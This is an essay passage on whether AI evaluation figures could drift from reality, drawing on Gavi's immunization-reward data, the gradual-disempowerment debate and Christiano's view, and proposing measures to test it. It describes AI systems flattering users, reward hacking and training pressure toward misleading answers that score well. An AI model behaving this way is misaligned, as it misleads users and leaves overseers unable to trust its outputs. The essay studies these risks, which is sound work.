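Users may also prefer not to know that an AI system is unreliable. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in more and more roles. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a response to that paper, includes a scenario in which most people choose AI systems that flatter them and ignore rigorous studies showing that those systems are unreliable. Ethiopia's health ministry is a small precedent, because it kept using its clinic figures although they cost it Gavi's rewards.

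But the same response argues that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who do well. A reader who commented on the paper also doubted that AI-generated media would leave everyone "completely fooled about the state of the world". The vaccination case gives this some support, since officials in Niassa noticed epidemics in areas that reported high coverage, but only after children had fallen ill. This protection works best when people can see the harm and connect it to its cause, which is harder with bad financial advice than with measles.

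### A small reward

The ISS rewards were small compared with what countries spent on immunization, but this did not keep the reports accurate. Their small size probably did help protect the surveys from manipulation, because few governments would persuade survey teams across a whole country to invent answers for so little money.

The stakes are higher in AI because a company whose main product is an AI system can gain customers and investors from good test scores. It therefore has more reason to influence whoever produces them.

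Training adds another kind of pressure. Developers adjust a model towards the answers that score well, and they score far more answers than the few hundred yearly reports the 51 ISS countries sent Gavi up to 2006. If misleading answers score well, the model will give more of them, even if nobody at the company wants that. A small payment to the company would not reduce this pressure, because it comes from the scoring itself.

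### Can anyone refute the fear?

Some critics object that no evidence could count against predictions like this. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise this objection to a more extreme claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say their own critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but no testable ones about earlier systems. A colleague who brings cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, they write, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence of a plot.

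Part of their objection applies to Christiano, though they were not writing about him. Because he expects corrections to work for a while, he can treat every successful correction as an early one. And if people may never agree that things have gone wrong, a lack of alarm isn't evidence against his view either.

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safer as cars and aircraft did, with developers releasing successive versions and fixing the problems they find. They say this process made OpenAI's language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This argument is a better answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think developers will get only one chance, than to Christiano. Aircraft became safer partly because crashes were obvious, whereas Christiano expects developers to get many chances but fears that people will become worse at seeing what needs fixing.

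Another reply is that the objection works in both directions. People who expect corrections to keep working can treat every failure as one more problem to fix, so today's evidence doesn't refute them either. But it is reasonable to ask anyone who predicts a catastrophe what early signs to look for, just as someone who predicts an asteroid strike should be able to say where in the sky to look. Christiano describes a gradual process, so it should leave signs before the end. Barnett and colleagues accept two possible early signs, flattery and reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. They count both among the most plausible risks because current systems already show them.

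*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* instead takes the slow pace as a reason to leave much of the work until later, when people understand the problem better and have capable AI to help them. ISS is a reason for caution about that plan, because Gavi kept paying on the basis of ministries' reports for five years after the 2003 warning.

### Evidence that would help decide

The most useful evidence would come from following the same measures over several generations of AI systems.

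| What to measure | Evidence against Christiano | Evidence for him |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between developers' figures and a random survey of users | Stays the same or shrinks as systems improve | Grows as systems improve |
| Time before outsiders discover an inflated figure | Gets shorter | Gets longer |
| What happens after a developer corrects a measure | The figures stay accurate | A new gap opens, sooner each time |
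| Users' answers compared with records that the AI system can't affect, such as bank records | Errors stay about the same size | Errors grow as systems improve |

A yearly survey of 1,600 users can detect a change of about 4 percentage points. It would soon reveal a gap that widened by 10 points from one generation to the next, but would take about four years to detect one that widened by a point a year.

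A single good result would prove little, for the same reason that ISS proves little, but several in a row would matter. Suppose the gap has a 60% chance of not growing from one generation to the next if Christiano is right, and a 90% chance if he is wrong. After five generations without growth, a reader who began with 30% confidence that he is right should be at about 5%. This assumes the five results are independent, but a fault in the survey could affect all of them, so the reader should stay somewhat above 5%.
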